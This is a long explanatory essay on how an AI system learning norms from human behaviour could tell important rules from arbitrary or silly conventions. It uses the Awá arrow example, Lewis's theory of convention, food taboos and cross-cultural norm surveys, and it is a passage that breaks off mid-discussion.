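# Telling important rules from arbitrary conventions when an AI system learns norms from human behaviour

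## What does it mean for a machine to learn rules by watching people?

Norm learning is the attempt to build machines that work out a community's rules from how its members behave. In this field, a norm is a rule that classes actions as acceptable or unacceptable and is enforced by members of a group. Some norms, such as keeping promises or driving slowly past a school, protect people. Others, such as dress codes, don't obviously protect anyone, but people enforce them too. A machine that learns by watching sees both kinds enforced and has to work out which ones matter. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) presents this problem to AI researchers through a thought experiment about arrows.

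Awá men, who are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, spend at least four hours a day making and mending arrows. Each man makes his arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, depending on his height, and uses only dark feathers. He smokes every part over a grill, including the feathers, and keeps the finished arrows warm in smoke unless they are bundled in the rafters. He doesn't share them, and when he dies the others bury them with him. The men also carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they took 402 arrows and used nine, killing most of their game with shotguns. These details come from fieldwork that Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal carried out between 2005 and 2009 and described in *Ontology of the self and material culture* (2010).

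Suppose an AI system has to learn arrow-making by watching these men. One standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a numerical score for outcomes, and the machine finds the behaviour that scores highest. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it a sensible choice. It infers what people want from what they do, assuming that they act to get it.

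A machine watching the Awá make arrows could infer more than one reward. If the reward is for arrows that fly well, smoking the shaft makes sense, because it may leave the wood harder and straighter. Smoking the feathers and keeping a finished arrow warm don't serve that reward, so the machine drops those steps as wasted effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think such a system might well pick out the useful steps, which is presumably what its designer wanted. It would then make arrows that fly well but break the village's rules, because it would let them go cold and might use bright feathers.

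Alternatively, the machine could infer a reward for doing each step exactly as the men do it. This reward fits the observations perfectly, as it would fit any others, and it leads the machine to copy everything, including the smoke, the dark feathers and the surplus bundles. Nobody objects to the machine's arrows, but it can't tell which steps matter or what they matter for. If firewood runs short, it has no reason to smoke the shaft rather than the feathers. It would also copy irrelevant habits, such as a teacher's whistling while he works.

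One clue that these practices are rules and not just inefficient craft is that the men do useless work, though they presumably know that a cold arrow flies too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put more weight on how the village treats the one man who makes his arrows differently. His are 2.3 metres long and have brightly coloured feathers. For the Awá, bright feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals, and are associated with the world of spirits and ancestors. People mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. The mockery is a sanction, meaning any penalty for breaking a rule, from silence or a raised eyebrow to exclusion, a fine or prison.

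This evidence is fairly thin because it rests on one man. His arrows depart from custom in length and colour, so the mockery is evidence about those two features. The example includes nobody who carries too few arrows or leaves his feathers unsmoked, and whether the village would penalise either is a guess. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The ethnographers describe the odd arrows as "another sign" of the man's loss of "Awá-ness", which suggests that he had drifted from the group in other ways. Hernando and colleagues also concluded that neither function nor symbolism alone explains the arrow-making, which they see as part of the selfhood of Awá men. A man might smoke his feathers because that is part of who he is, without considering how his neighbours would react. The thought experiment still works, but a machine in the village would face the same difficulty, because it would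 see a single deviant who differs in several ways at once and have nobody to explain which difference caused the laughter.

### Why not write the rules down?

Giving the machine a list of rules would be simpler, and current systems do fairly well when they have one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed language models as newcomers in small simulated communities, each with a hidden rule, and counted how often a model finished its errand without breaking the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7% of the time when the researchers told it the rule, and 44.0% when it had to work the rule out from the others' behaviour and the penalties it saw. Claude Opus 5 did best of the models that weren't told the rule, at 55.3%.

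Nobody has a complete list of a group's rules. Li and colleagues describe a new employee at a care home, who must find out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when she may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. She learns these rules from corrections and disapproving looks. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reading the Room* how many such rules there are. A group classifies almost every action, and "you may read what you like" is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous books, so a complete list would have to cover what the group permits as well as what it forbids. Members can't recite such a list, because they don't notice much of what is on it and take it for granted as the way things are done.

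Any list would also hold for only one group at one time. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), by Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Societies with a more individualistic morality were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that people thought had bad consequences in a particular situation. Mälardalen University's summary of the survey, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), reports that the similarities are much greater than the differences, so what a machine learns about one society's norms should help it in another. It can still get particular norms wrong, and norms change over time. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, the survey shows that norms have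 become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

Some norms change much faster than that. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the arrow paper who works on law and AI governance, said in a September 2020 talk that a year earlier she would have broken a rule by walking outside in a mask. The Schwartz Reisman Institute summarises the talk in *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*

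The wording of a written rule is an unreliable guide to what people enforce. A newcomer who sees driver after driver run a red light on empty roads in the middle of the night may conclude that this is OK. Whether exceeding a speed limit counts as a violation can depend on visibility or on whether children are nearby. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield describes an experiment in which she and her colleagues showed people a picture of an outfit. They asked some whether it had short sleeves and others whether it violated a rule against short sleeves. Although these are the same question on paper, people asked about the rule were generally less likely to say yes. A machine that detected short sleeves perfectly and applied the rule as written would presumably find more violations than people do.

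The machine has to learn from reactions, as people do. Hadfield gives the example of a bus passenger who notices how others respond to bad language, or to someone who won't give up a seat for a pregnant woman. Researchers call this skill normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which rules a community enforces and to act on them. But reactions are often poor evidence because, as Wynn and colleagues point out, people tend to punish with silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies which rule was broken.

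### Important rules and silly rules

Knowing which rules a group enforces is not enough to tell which ones are important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules from silly ones by who benefits. A rule is important if one person's following it directly benefits someone else. When a driver keeps to the speed limit, for example, other people on the road are less likely to be in an accident. A silly rule is also enforced, but following it gives no one else a direct material benefit. Their example is a dress code that requires a head covering in public. Someone who goes bareheaded may offend onlookers, and they may punish her for it, but they are no worse off materially. In the paper's formal model, the two kinds of rule differ in one payoff. Under an important rule, the potential victim gains $R$ if the bystander is someone who punishes violations and loses $R$ if not. Under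 a silly rule, that payoff is zero either way.

The word "silly" is meant to shock, not to express contempt. The rules can mean a great deal to the people who live by them, as the feathers do to the Awá.

The word "material" in the definition excludes offence, since otherwise any rule that anybody minded about would count as important. "Direct" excludes benefits to the group as a whole, which may be considerable. The paper's simulations suggest that silly rules that are easy to follow help members judge whether the important ones will hold. Because the benefit has to go to someone else, a rule that protects only the person who follows it also counts as silly. Read literally, the definition would make a helmet rule for cyclists silly, though most people probably don't think of helmets that way.

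Whether a rule about a given behaviour is important or arbitrary can also change. In 2019, the unspoken rule against wearing masks in the street protected nobody. By the time of Hadfield's talk the expectation had reversed, and wearing one was, in her words, "not silly at all", a change that a machine could not have learned from the mask itself.

The arrows do not illustrate the distinction very well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the non-functional arrow rules silly, but a rule that does nothing for the arrow may still benefit other people. A straight shaft helps the man who shoots it, whether or not any rule requires one. Suppose the village also forbade people to leave sharp bamboo points on the path. That rule would be important because it would protect others from injury, but a learner that kept only the rules that make arrows fly would discard it along with the rule about smoked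 feathers. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), a later paper on the same idea, gives clearer examples of important rules: those that govern the sharing of resources or prohibit harmful conduct.

### Two separate tasks

A machine in the village therefore has to find out whether a regular behaviour is an enforced rule or a habit, and whether an enforced rule is important or silly.

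A habit is a regular behaviour of one person that nobody enforces. *Social rules for agent systems* (2020) similarly defines a behavioural pattern as any repeated behaviour, whether or not it is social, and says that such patterns can become conventions, and conventions can become social norms. Wynn and colleagues describe a group that requires a smiley face in every message. One member also writes in lowercase, and another often uses exclamation marks. A competent newcomer adopts only the smiley face. The language models in their experiments tended to copy the habits along with the rule. Li and colleagues got a better result in a narrower test. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other group members an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, but it performed worse on two of the eight.

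Telling important from silly needs a different sort of evidence, and a little notation shows why. Take a man who smokes his feathers at a cost in effort $e$. Say he gets some improvement in the arrow, $f$, and some satisfaction from doing things his usual way, $h$, and that he avoids an expected penalty, $s$. If he acts to get what he wants, he smokes them when

$$f + h + s > e.$$

Watching him work shows that the left side of the inequality is bigger than the right, but not how much each term on the left contributes. To tell a rule from a habit, the machine has to estimate $s$. The obvious way is to watch how others react when somebody skips the step, which is why the man with the bright feathers is so useful.

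Now let $b$ be the direct benefit to other people. A rule is important when $b$ is greater than zero, but $b$ enters the inequality only to the extent that the man cares about his neighbours. The same inequality describes a driver who slows down for fear of a fine and a woman who covers her head for fear of a scolding. A machine could therefore correctly list every rule the group enforces without identifying which ones protect anyone.

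The experiments with language models above do not answer that question. Li et al. and Wynn et al. used arbitrary rules in their tests so that a model could not rely on norms it had learned in training. A model with a perfect score on either test might still be unable to tell that keeping a promise matters more than following a dress code.

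## Can a rule be arbitrary and still matter?

An arbitrary rule can matter as much as any other. People drive on the left in Britain and on the right in the United States, and Sweden switched from left to right in 1967. Either side works, but a driver who picks the wrong one may kill somebody. A rule is arbitrary if its content could have been different at no loss, regardless of whether it is important in the sense of directly benefiting other people.

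| | Following it directly benefits someone else | Following it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Content could have been different at no loss | Driving on the left | Wearing a black tie to a formal dinner |
| Content could not have been different at no loss | Slowing down near a school | Wearing a helmet on a bicycle |

The helmet rule is the most awkward entry in the table. It belongs in the right-hand column because a helmet protects only the wearer, but its content isn't arbitrary, since a straw hat wouldn't give the same protection. Few rules belong in this cell, but this one shows that a rule can be "silly" without being arbitrary.

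Whether a rule is arbitrary also depends on how one describes it. Drivers near a school need some speed limit, but 30 kilometres an hour is hardly better than 31. Drivers on a two-lane road need to agree on a side, but it doesn't matter which. Many rules are only partly arbitrary, so a machine that labels the whole rule as arbitrary or not will be wrong about part of it.

### Coordination conventions

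In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis uses an example from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, to explain how people can have good reason to follow an arbitrary rule. The telephone system there used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. If both had rung, both would have found the line busy. The rule could just as well have been that the older person rang back, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet.

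Lewis calls such a situation a coordination problem. People's interests largely coincide, and there are at least two combinations of actions in which everyone does best by playing their part and nobody would be better off if any one person acted differently. A convention is a regular solution to a problem of this kind that keeps coming up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his fuller definition, under which a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if the members have common knowledge that, whenever the situation arises:

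1. everyone follows the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. as long as at most one person departs from it, everyone would rather that nobody did;
5. there is an incompatible regularity about which everyone would feel the same way, if at most one person departed from that.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A convention must have an alternative, which makes it arbitrary. Everyone must also want the last person to comply, which brings the convention close to being important, because each person's compliance gives the others something they want.

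Driving shows how the two fit together. Suppose that a share $p$ of drivers keep left, and that two drivers who meet on incompatible sides crash, at a cost of $L$ to each. By keeping left and not right, a driver saves an oncoming driver $L$ if she is also keeping left, and costs her $L$ if she is keeping right. The expected benefit to her is

$$b = pL - (1-p)L = (2p-1)L.$$

The benefit of keeping left, $b$, is $0.98L$ when 99% of drivers keep left and $-0.98L$ when 1% do, so the act that protects people in Britain endangers them in the United States. A learner that stores one fixed value for keeping left will make mistakes when it moves from one country to the other. It has to represent how the benefit depends on what other people do. Slowing down near a school, by contrast, helps the children however fast everyone else drives.

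The police may also fine people who drive on the wrong side, which can make the rule look like any other that people obey for fear of a penalty. Lewis argues that the penalty makes no important difference. In the example, a driver who faces a fine of $s$ for keeping right, and who cares only about her own costs, will keep left when

$$(1-p)L < pL + s, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{s}{2L}.$$

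If a fine for keeping right is a fiftieth as bad for a driver as a crash, it lowers the share of other drivers who must keep left for her to do the same from 50% to 49%. Where nearly everyone already keeps left, she would do so without the fine.

Lewis's conventions differ slightly from arbitrary rules that pass the payoff test, because he counts preferences of every kind and the test counts only material benefits. Suppose the guests at a party all dress alike. If they want everyone to match, themselves included, Lewis says they have a convention, even though nobody loses anything material when one guest wears a clown suit. If many of them are nasty people who would enjoy having someone to sneer at, he says they don't have one. An AI system observing the two parties might not be able to tell them apart, since the guests differ only in what they wish other people would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia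 of Philosophy reports an objection from Wayne Davis, who doubts that fashion solves a coordination problem at all, because people don't usually care how others dress.

The machine also can't find out whether a rule is arbitrary simply by asking the people who follow it. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that they still speak it by convention, because they could have learned another language with similar effort and it would have served them about as well. The Awá might likewise deny that dark feathers are optional, because they associate bright ones with the world of spirits.

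Arbitrariness also comes in degrees. Lewis doesn't require the alternatives to be equally good, and Oberlin's rule was slightly better than the others because the original caller might still remember the number. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor proposes a measure of arbitrariness based on how likely an outcome was to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. The rows of the table are therefore better read as the two ends of a scale.

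A convention doesn't have to be a norm, since people can keep one without enforcing it. Lewis thought that conventions would tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences as well as their own. Margaret Gilbert replied that rational people could keep a convention without punishing anyone or thinking of it as a norm. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, go further and argue that the two differ in both concept and function, so neither should be treated as a kind of the other. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) extends Lewis's idea to conventions that one person keeps alone. Always leaving the keys in the same bowl might be an example. Nobody enforces it and another bowl would have worked as well, but a household robot that dismissed it as a mere habit and moved the keys would inconvenience their owner.

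### Wrong in itself, or wrong because forbidden?

Lawyers have an older distinction between acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, and acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them, such as driving without a licence. Driving on the right in Britain seems to be the second kind, because it wasn't wrong before people settled on the left. But breaking a legally enforced dress code is also the second kind. The distinction is about whether an act would be wrong without the rule, which is also one of the questions in the psychologist Elliot Turiel's tests, and it doesn't show how much damage a violation does. On Lewis's account, the danger of driving on the right comes from the other drivers and would remain if the law were repealed, but the distinction makes the prohibition look like the source of the danger.

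Nicholas Southwood looks at people's reasons instead. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), he considers two standard ways of separating moral judgements from conventional ones, by the form or by the content of the principles involved. The payoff definition seems closest to the content approach, because it sorts rules by what they do for people. Southwood thinks the best versions of both approaches face serious difficulties. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he objects that they have counterexamples and don't explain the difference in the right way. On his own "Grounds View", a conventional judgement rests directly on a social practice, while a moral judgement involves a practice only derivatively, if at all.

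Someone who says "wear a black tie, because that's what people wear here" is giving the practice itself as the reason. In "keep left or you'll hit somebody", the reason is harm, and the practice matters only because it determines where the other cars are. Southwood would presumably count the warning about the road as a moral judgement, but another driver might keep left just because that's how people drive here. His distinction therefore sorts judgements rather than rules, since two people can make different kinds of judgement about the same rule. To apply it, a machine would have to know each driver's reasons, which it can't learn just from seeing that both keep left.

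### Rules that express respect

David Hume observed that a Spanish host goes out of his house before his guest to show that he leaves the guest master of everything, while in other countries the host goes out last as a mark of deference. The philosopher Sarah Buss uses this example in *Appearing Respectful* (1999) to argue that manners have a moral purpose. Who goes through the door first is arbitrary, but she thinks people owe one another the respect that the gesture expresses, and that politeness is the only way to express it directly. The guest is pleased because he understands what the gesture means, so a Spaniard abroad might take the local version as a slight.

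Buss asks readers to imagine a community in which everyone lets everyone else pursue their own aims and nobody worries that this will change. Someone there could still examine her fingernails whenever a neighbour tried to talk to her. Buss thinks this would fail to treat the neighbour with respect, even though it wouldn't stop him from doing anything. She admits she can't prove this, and a reader who thinks respect just means leaving people free to live as they choose need not agree. Drawing on John Rawls, she also argues that rude treatment can make people doubt that their plans are worth carrying out, which is more serious than a moment's offence.

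The payoff definition leaves out all offence, but one could loosen it to count insults to the person an action is directed at. A guest whose host snubs him is worse off in a way that a stranger who notices a misplaced fork is not. Greeting guests would then be an important rule, and fork placement would still be a silly one. Buss makes a similar allowance by not claiming that her argument covers every rule of etiquette. The definition would still work after this change, but its boundary would be less clear, because onlookers can take almost any violation personally. Some people who object to a bare head in public may see it as an insult to them or to their faith.

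A machine that learns manners therefore has to learn what an action means to the other person, because copying the action won't always be enough. Buss points out that good manners can require someone to break their own code if the other person would mistake the polite gesture for a rude one. Buss also thinks that other moral demands usually override politeness, but that people should probably sometimes break a promise to avoid hurting someone's feelings, so it would be too simple to rank every rule about respect below every rule about material harm.

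### Rules with a hidden function

In Fiji, food taboos steer pregnant and breastfeeding women away from the most toxic marine species. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, found that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. People who rely on traditional practices like these often don't know how the practices help them.

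The Fijian taboo is important by the payoff definition because a woman who keeps it presumably protects the child she is carrying or nursing. The benefit to herself doesn't count. A lower risk is enough of a benefit, as it is for speed limits. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe silly rules as having "no discernible direct impact on welfare". Someone who can't tell that the fish are toxic might reasonably call the taboo silly by that wording.

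The definition can also include delayed effects, as long as they fall on particular people and not just on the group as a whole. A taboo that kept a child from getting ill ten years later would still benefit that child.

A machine shouldn't conclude that a rule protects nobody just because people can't say whom it protects. Some fishers in Madagascar associate eating crab during pregnancy with infants who salivate too much, and eating dolphin or moray with witchcraft. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* (2025) suggests that such taboos may nonetheless protect mothers and children from real dangers, but this is a hypothesis. The machine should treat $b$ as uncertain and look for evidence beyond people's explanations, such as what the avoided foods contain.

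Not every old taboo has a hidden benefit. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women avoid foods such as milk, eggs, fruit and nuts, and evidence that these taboos contribute to undernutrition in mother and fetus. A machine that saw only which foods women avoided, and how others reacted when women ate them, could not tell these taboos from the Fijian ones.

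### Conventions that do harm

A taboo that leaves a child undernourished affects someone else, but it is neither important nor silly in the intended sense. In the notation used above, $b$ is negative. The arrow paper's formal model defines an important interaction as one with a nonzero payoff, which could include harm, but it then sets the payoffs so that the other person always gains from compliance. The model therefore can't represent a rule that hurts people when others follow it.

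Some rules benefit one person at another's expense. *Food taboos* describes communities in Papua New Guinea that forbid women fresh meat and red forest fruits, and notes that part of society tends to use taboos to keep certain foods for itself. If a woman's obedience leaves more meat for the men, it directly benefits someone else, so the rule passes the payoff test. A machine that took "important" to mean "worth upholding" would then uphold a rule that favours men at women's expense.

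Counting meaning as a payoff doesn't solve this problem. Buss describes a caste code in India under which Untouchables had to call their children "calves" or something similar, and call themselves humble dogs when they spoke to Brahmins. Nobody gains or loses anything material when a man calls himself a dog. The rule is important if deference counts as a benefit to the Brahmin, but it does grave harm if humiliation counts as a loss to the speaker. A single total would hide this, so the learner needs to record each affected person's gain or loss separately.

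Harsh enforcement doesn't show that a rule protects anyone either. Buss quotes Sanyika Shakur, a former gang member from Los Angeles, who wrote that stepping on someone's shoe was punishable by death where he lived.

A convention can also do harm when no single act of compliance hurts anybody. Lewis borrows an example from Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters who go after the stag together get a payoff of 2 each. A hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If both are hunting hares, neither gains by switching alone. Lewis counts hunting hares as a convention too, though not a good one. Seumas Miller disagrees, arguing that someone hunting hares doesn't care what the other person hunts.

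Suppose a group of such hunters punishes anyone who tries for a stag. One hunter's obedience does nothing for the others, who catch their hares either way, so the rule is silly by the payoff test. Yet the rule also keeps everyone at half of what they could have. The payoff test misses this harm because it measures only what happens when one person breaks the rule and everyone else keeps following it. To find the harm, a machine would have to compare how the group does under this rule and under a different one. If nobody in the village has ever hunted a stag, the machine can't learn what the hunters are missing just by watching them.

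## What goes wrong if a learner treats every enforced rule alike?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine that can't tell important rules from silly ones will make two mistakes. It will expect all rules to vary equally between communities, and when it can't keep all of them, it will cut back on them equally. The paper supports both claims only by argument, since its simulations are about how silly rules affect a group's survival. Some invented figures illustrate how large the mistakes could be.

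### Predicting the rules of a new community

Important rules do something useful, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect them to differ between places only for a reason. An island without cars, for example, doesn't need a speed limit. Silly rules can differ without a reason. A machine that ignores this difference will overestimate the chance that a new place has a familiar dress code and underestimate the chance that it has a rule against speeding.

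Suppose a machine has learned ten rules in one town, five important and five silly. Each important rule has a 0.95 probability of holding in the next town, and each silly rule has a 0.15 probability. A machine that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds uses the average, 0.55, for every rule.

| | Rules learned in the first town | Number the machine expects in the next town | Average number that really hold there |
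|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 5 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Silly | 5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The machine gets the total right, so counting the rules wouldn't reveal the problem. Asked which rules hold in the next town, it would predict that all ten do, because it gives each a probability of 0.55, and it would get 5.5 right on average. A machine that distinguished important rules from silly ones would predict that only the important ones hold, and would get nine right on average.

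It doesn't have to sort the rules perfectly to do better. If it puts a share $q$ of each kind in the right category, the average number of correct answers is

$$9q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 8q,$$

which is more than 5.5 once $q$ exceeds about 56%. This treats all wrong answers as equally bad, though, and failing to expect a rule that protects people may be much worse than expecting a dress code that isn't there.

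How much the distinction helps depends on what else the machine has seen. Suppose it has visited $n$ more towns and found a particular rule in $k$ of them. One reasonable way to estimate the chance of finding it in the next town is to combine those visits with a starting guess, $p$, which here counts for as much as four visits:

$$\frac{k + 4p}{n + 4}.$$

For a silly rule that turns up in 15% of towns, the estimates are as follows.

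| Further towns visited | Towns with the rule | Estimate starting from 0.55 | Estimate starting from 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Distinguishing important rules from silly ones helps a learner a great deal when it has seen a rule in only one village, like the rule about dark feathers, because it then relies heavily on its starting guess. The distinction adds little once the learner has seen the rule in many societies. But a learner that has seen only one village can't use variation between societies to tell whether the rule is important or silly, so it needs other evidence.

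A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a bad action. A machine that understood why drivers slow down near a school would slow down near one even in a town without the rule. It needs predictions mainly to anticipate other people. For example, a delivery robot about to cross the road has to predict how fast the cars will come.

Coordination conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, can be important and still vary between countries. A machine that gave "keep left" a 95% chance of holding in the next country because the rule is important would be dangerously overconfident. It could safely expect drivers there to keep to one side, but not that the side would be the left. Whether a rule is arbitrary therefore seems a better guide to whether it will vary. Whether the rule benefits other people matters more for deciding which rules to keep when the machine can't keep them all.

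### Choosing which rules to keep

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that treating all rules as equally important works well in ordinary circumstances, when the machine can follow them all. It works badly when following them all would require great sacrifices.

Suppose a machine has four rules to keep but only enough time for two. Two of the rules are important, and breaking either does 10 units of harm to other people. The other two are silly rules. Breaking either does no material harm, but it causes offence, which we count as 1 unit. If the machine picks which two rules to keep at random, it does 11 units of harm on average. It has a one in six chance of breaking both important rules (20 units), the same chance of breaking both silly rules (2 units), and otherwise breaks one of each (11 units). If it keeps the important rules first, it always does 2 units of harm.

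The machine might instead only half-follow all four rules. If half-following a rule does half the damage of breaking it, the loss is again 11. But a robot that brakes half as hard as it should at a crossing may still hit someone. If half-following a rule is no better than breaking it, the loss is 22, and dropping two rules at random would have been better.

Putting important rules first works in this example because every rule takes the same amount of time. Suppose instead that one of the two important rules takes all the available time and each of the other three rules takes half. If the machine keeps the slow rule, it breaks the rest, for a total harm of 12. If it keeps the other important rule and one minor rule, the total is 11. A machine that can't keep every rule therefore needs estimates of how much harm each violation does and how much effort each rule takes. The label "important"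 is a rough substitute for these estimates. It also doesn't help when two important rules conflict, as when a robot that has promised to deliver medicine by noon passes an injured cyclist. A machine that has only watched people with time to keep all their rules has no examples of what they drop first.

Both of the assumptions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against appear in a recent mathematical model of changing norms. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent the values that suit a society as a point in a space. Some dimensions of the space are global, and others matter only to a particular group. When norms drift gradually, the point moves in a random direction, so no dimension is more likely to change than any other. A person whose values are a distance $d$ from the point gets a direct utility of

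$$U = e^{-\beta d^2},$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily the society penalises people for being out of step. If $\beta$ is 1, a person who is off by 0.5 on any one dimension has a utility of 0.78, whether the dimension is about harming others or about clothes. Giving one dimension ten times the weight would lower the utility of missing on that dimension to 0.08 and leave the others at 0.78.

Tomašev and colleagues built the model to study value lock-in, in which an AI assistant holds its user to an outdated picture of their values. Equal weights may be a harmless simplification for that purpose, but they leave the model unable to distinguish an assistant with outdated norms about dress from one with outdated norms about who deserves protection.

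### Do important rules really vary less?

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements in 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific society, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

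This is impressive agreement about what is good, but the seven did not appear equally often. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 90% of the societies, helping relatives in 78%, and dividing disputed resources in only 15%. The last figure happens to match the invented one for silly rules, though it is probably much too low. A society may have a rule that its ethnographers didn't mention, and Curry and colleagues tended to find more of the seven in societies that had been written about more. They also left out general praise for sharing, because they often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all.

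A more basic problem is that the study didn't count any silly rules, so it can't test whether important rules vary less than silly ones. Its categories are also very broad. Nearly every society approved of respecting property, but societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that narrower categories would have appeared in fewer societies. A machine picking mangoes needs the narrow rule to determine whether a tree belongs to someone. And if "respect property" counts as one rule, "dress properly" should too, and that might also appear in 90% of societies.

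The categories also don't cleanly separate important rules from arbitrary conventions. The instructions for classifying the paragraphs list "adopting local conventions" as a way of helping one's group. So if an ethnographer writes that people think well of those who wear the customary clothes, that remark could count as evidence of a universal cooperative value, even though the clothes differ from place to place.

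In a comment on Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that people also moralise behaviour that has little to do with cooperation. He doubts that any culture is indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse, and says that none is morally indifferent to sexual behaviour such as masturbation or infidelity. If he is right, rules on some of these topics are about as widespread as rules against theft, despite having no obvious benefit to others. Bloom offers no data, and people who all care about the dead may still disagree about whether to bury or burn them.

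Societies that share the same important rules may still rank them differently, which matters to a machine that has to choose between those rules. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that some societies treated revenge as an overwhelming duty while others put solidarity first. They couldn't check this, because they recorded only whether a value was present. But an earlier survey listed in their supplement found that people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how much to tolerate various antisocial acts and how severely to punish them. A machine could perhaps transfer its ranking of antisocial acts between countries more safely than its ranking of duties.

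The other half of the premise is that rules with little at stake vary a lot. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* is a better test of this, because the 150 norms it covers in 90 societies are mundane. People rated how appropriate it was to do 15 things, such as sing, flirt or eat, in each of ten situations, such as a funeral, a library or a job interview. The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies, whereas they should have differed a lot between countries if such norms varied arbitrarily. They had also changed little in twenty years. In the 22 societies for which the researchers compared old and new ratings, the biggest average change was for crying, which had become more acceptable by about half a step on a six-step scale.

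On this evidence, a probability of 0.15 is far too low for ordinary good manners. It may still be about right for dress codes or arrow feathers, because the survey could hardly have detected rules like those. The researchers asked about the same behaviours everywhere, none involving clothing, and about settings that exist in most countries, such as cinemas and offices. A rule unique to one village would never appear on such a list. More than half of the respondents were students, and the average age was 27, so respondents from different societies may also have been more alike than the societies themselves. But the researchers found that students and non-students hardly differed in their moral values.

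The survey also allows a rough comparison between norms that protect others and norms that don't. Some respondents said whether someone who disapproved of each behaviour would mainly find it inconsiderate, vulgar or lacking in sense. Inconsiderate behaviour, which the researchers define as having negative consequences for others, comes closest to breaking an important rule, although some of it, such as laughing in a library, does little harm.

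In the survey, norms about inconsiderate behaviour differed more with a society's values than norms about vulgar behaviour did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if important rules varied less. The researchers scored each society on how far it puts concerns such as care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. A one-point rise in this score went with a change of 0.09 in the effect of inconsiderateness on the ratings, but only 0.04 in the effect of vulgarity. Norms also tightened more for inconsiderate behaviour than for vulgar behaviour over the twenty years. The comparison between societies covers only the variation that goes with this one score, so it doesn't show which kind of norm varies more overall. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that norms protecting other people stay fixed while other norms change.

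Inconsiderateness also depended much more on the situation than vulgarity did. The behaviour itself accounted for 91% of the variation in how vulgar people found something, but only 40% of the variation in how inconsiderate they found it. A loud laugh disturbs people in a library but not at a party. This suggests a better version of the premise, closer to what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote, in which important rules may vary a good deal but do so for reasons. A machine that had learned that noise disturbs readers could predict a rule about laughing in a reading room it had never observed. Giving every important rule the same high probability would be a cruder use of the distinction, and the two studies don't support a gap as wide as 0.95 against 0.15 for rules in general.

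It is hard for a machine that learns from penalties to tell the two kinds of rule apart, because people seem to enforce them in much the same way. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people how appropriate it would be to respond to various violations with an angry remark, gossip, avoidance or nothing at all. Four of the violations were merely out of place, such as wearing headphones at a funeral or singing in a library. Another was a failure to cooperate, shown as an animation. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* describes four coloured triangles in the animation that take turns moving small circles from a shared pile to their own corners, until the purple one takes all that are left.

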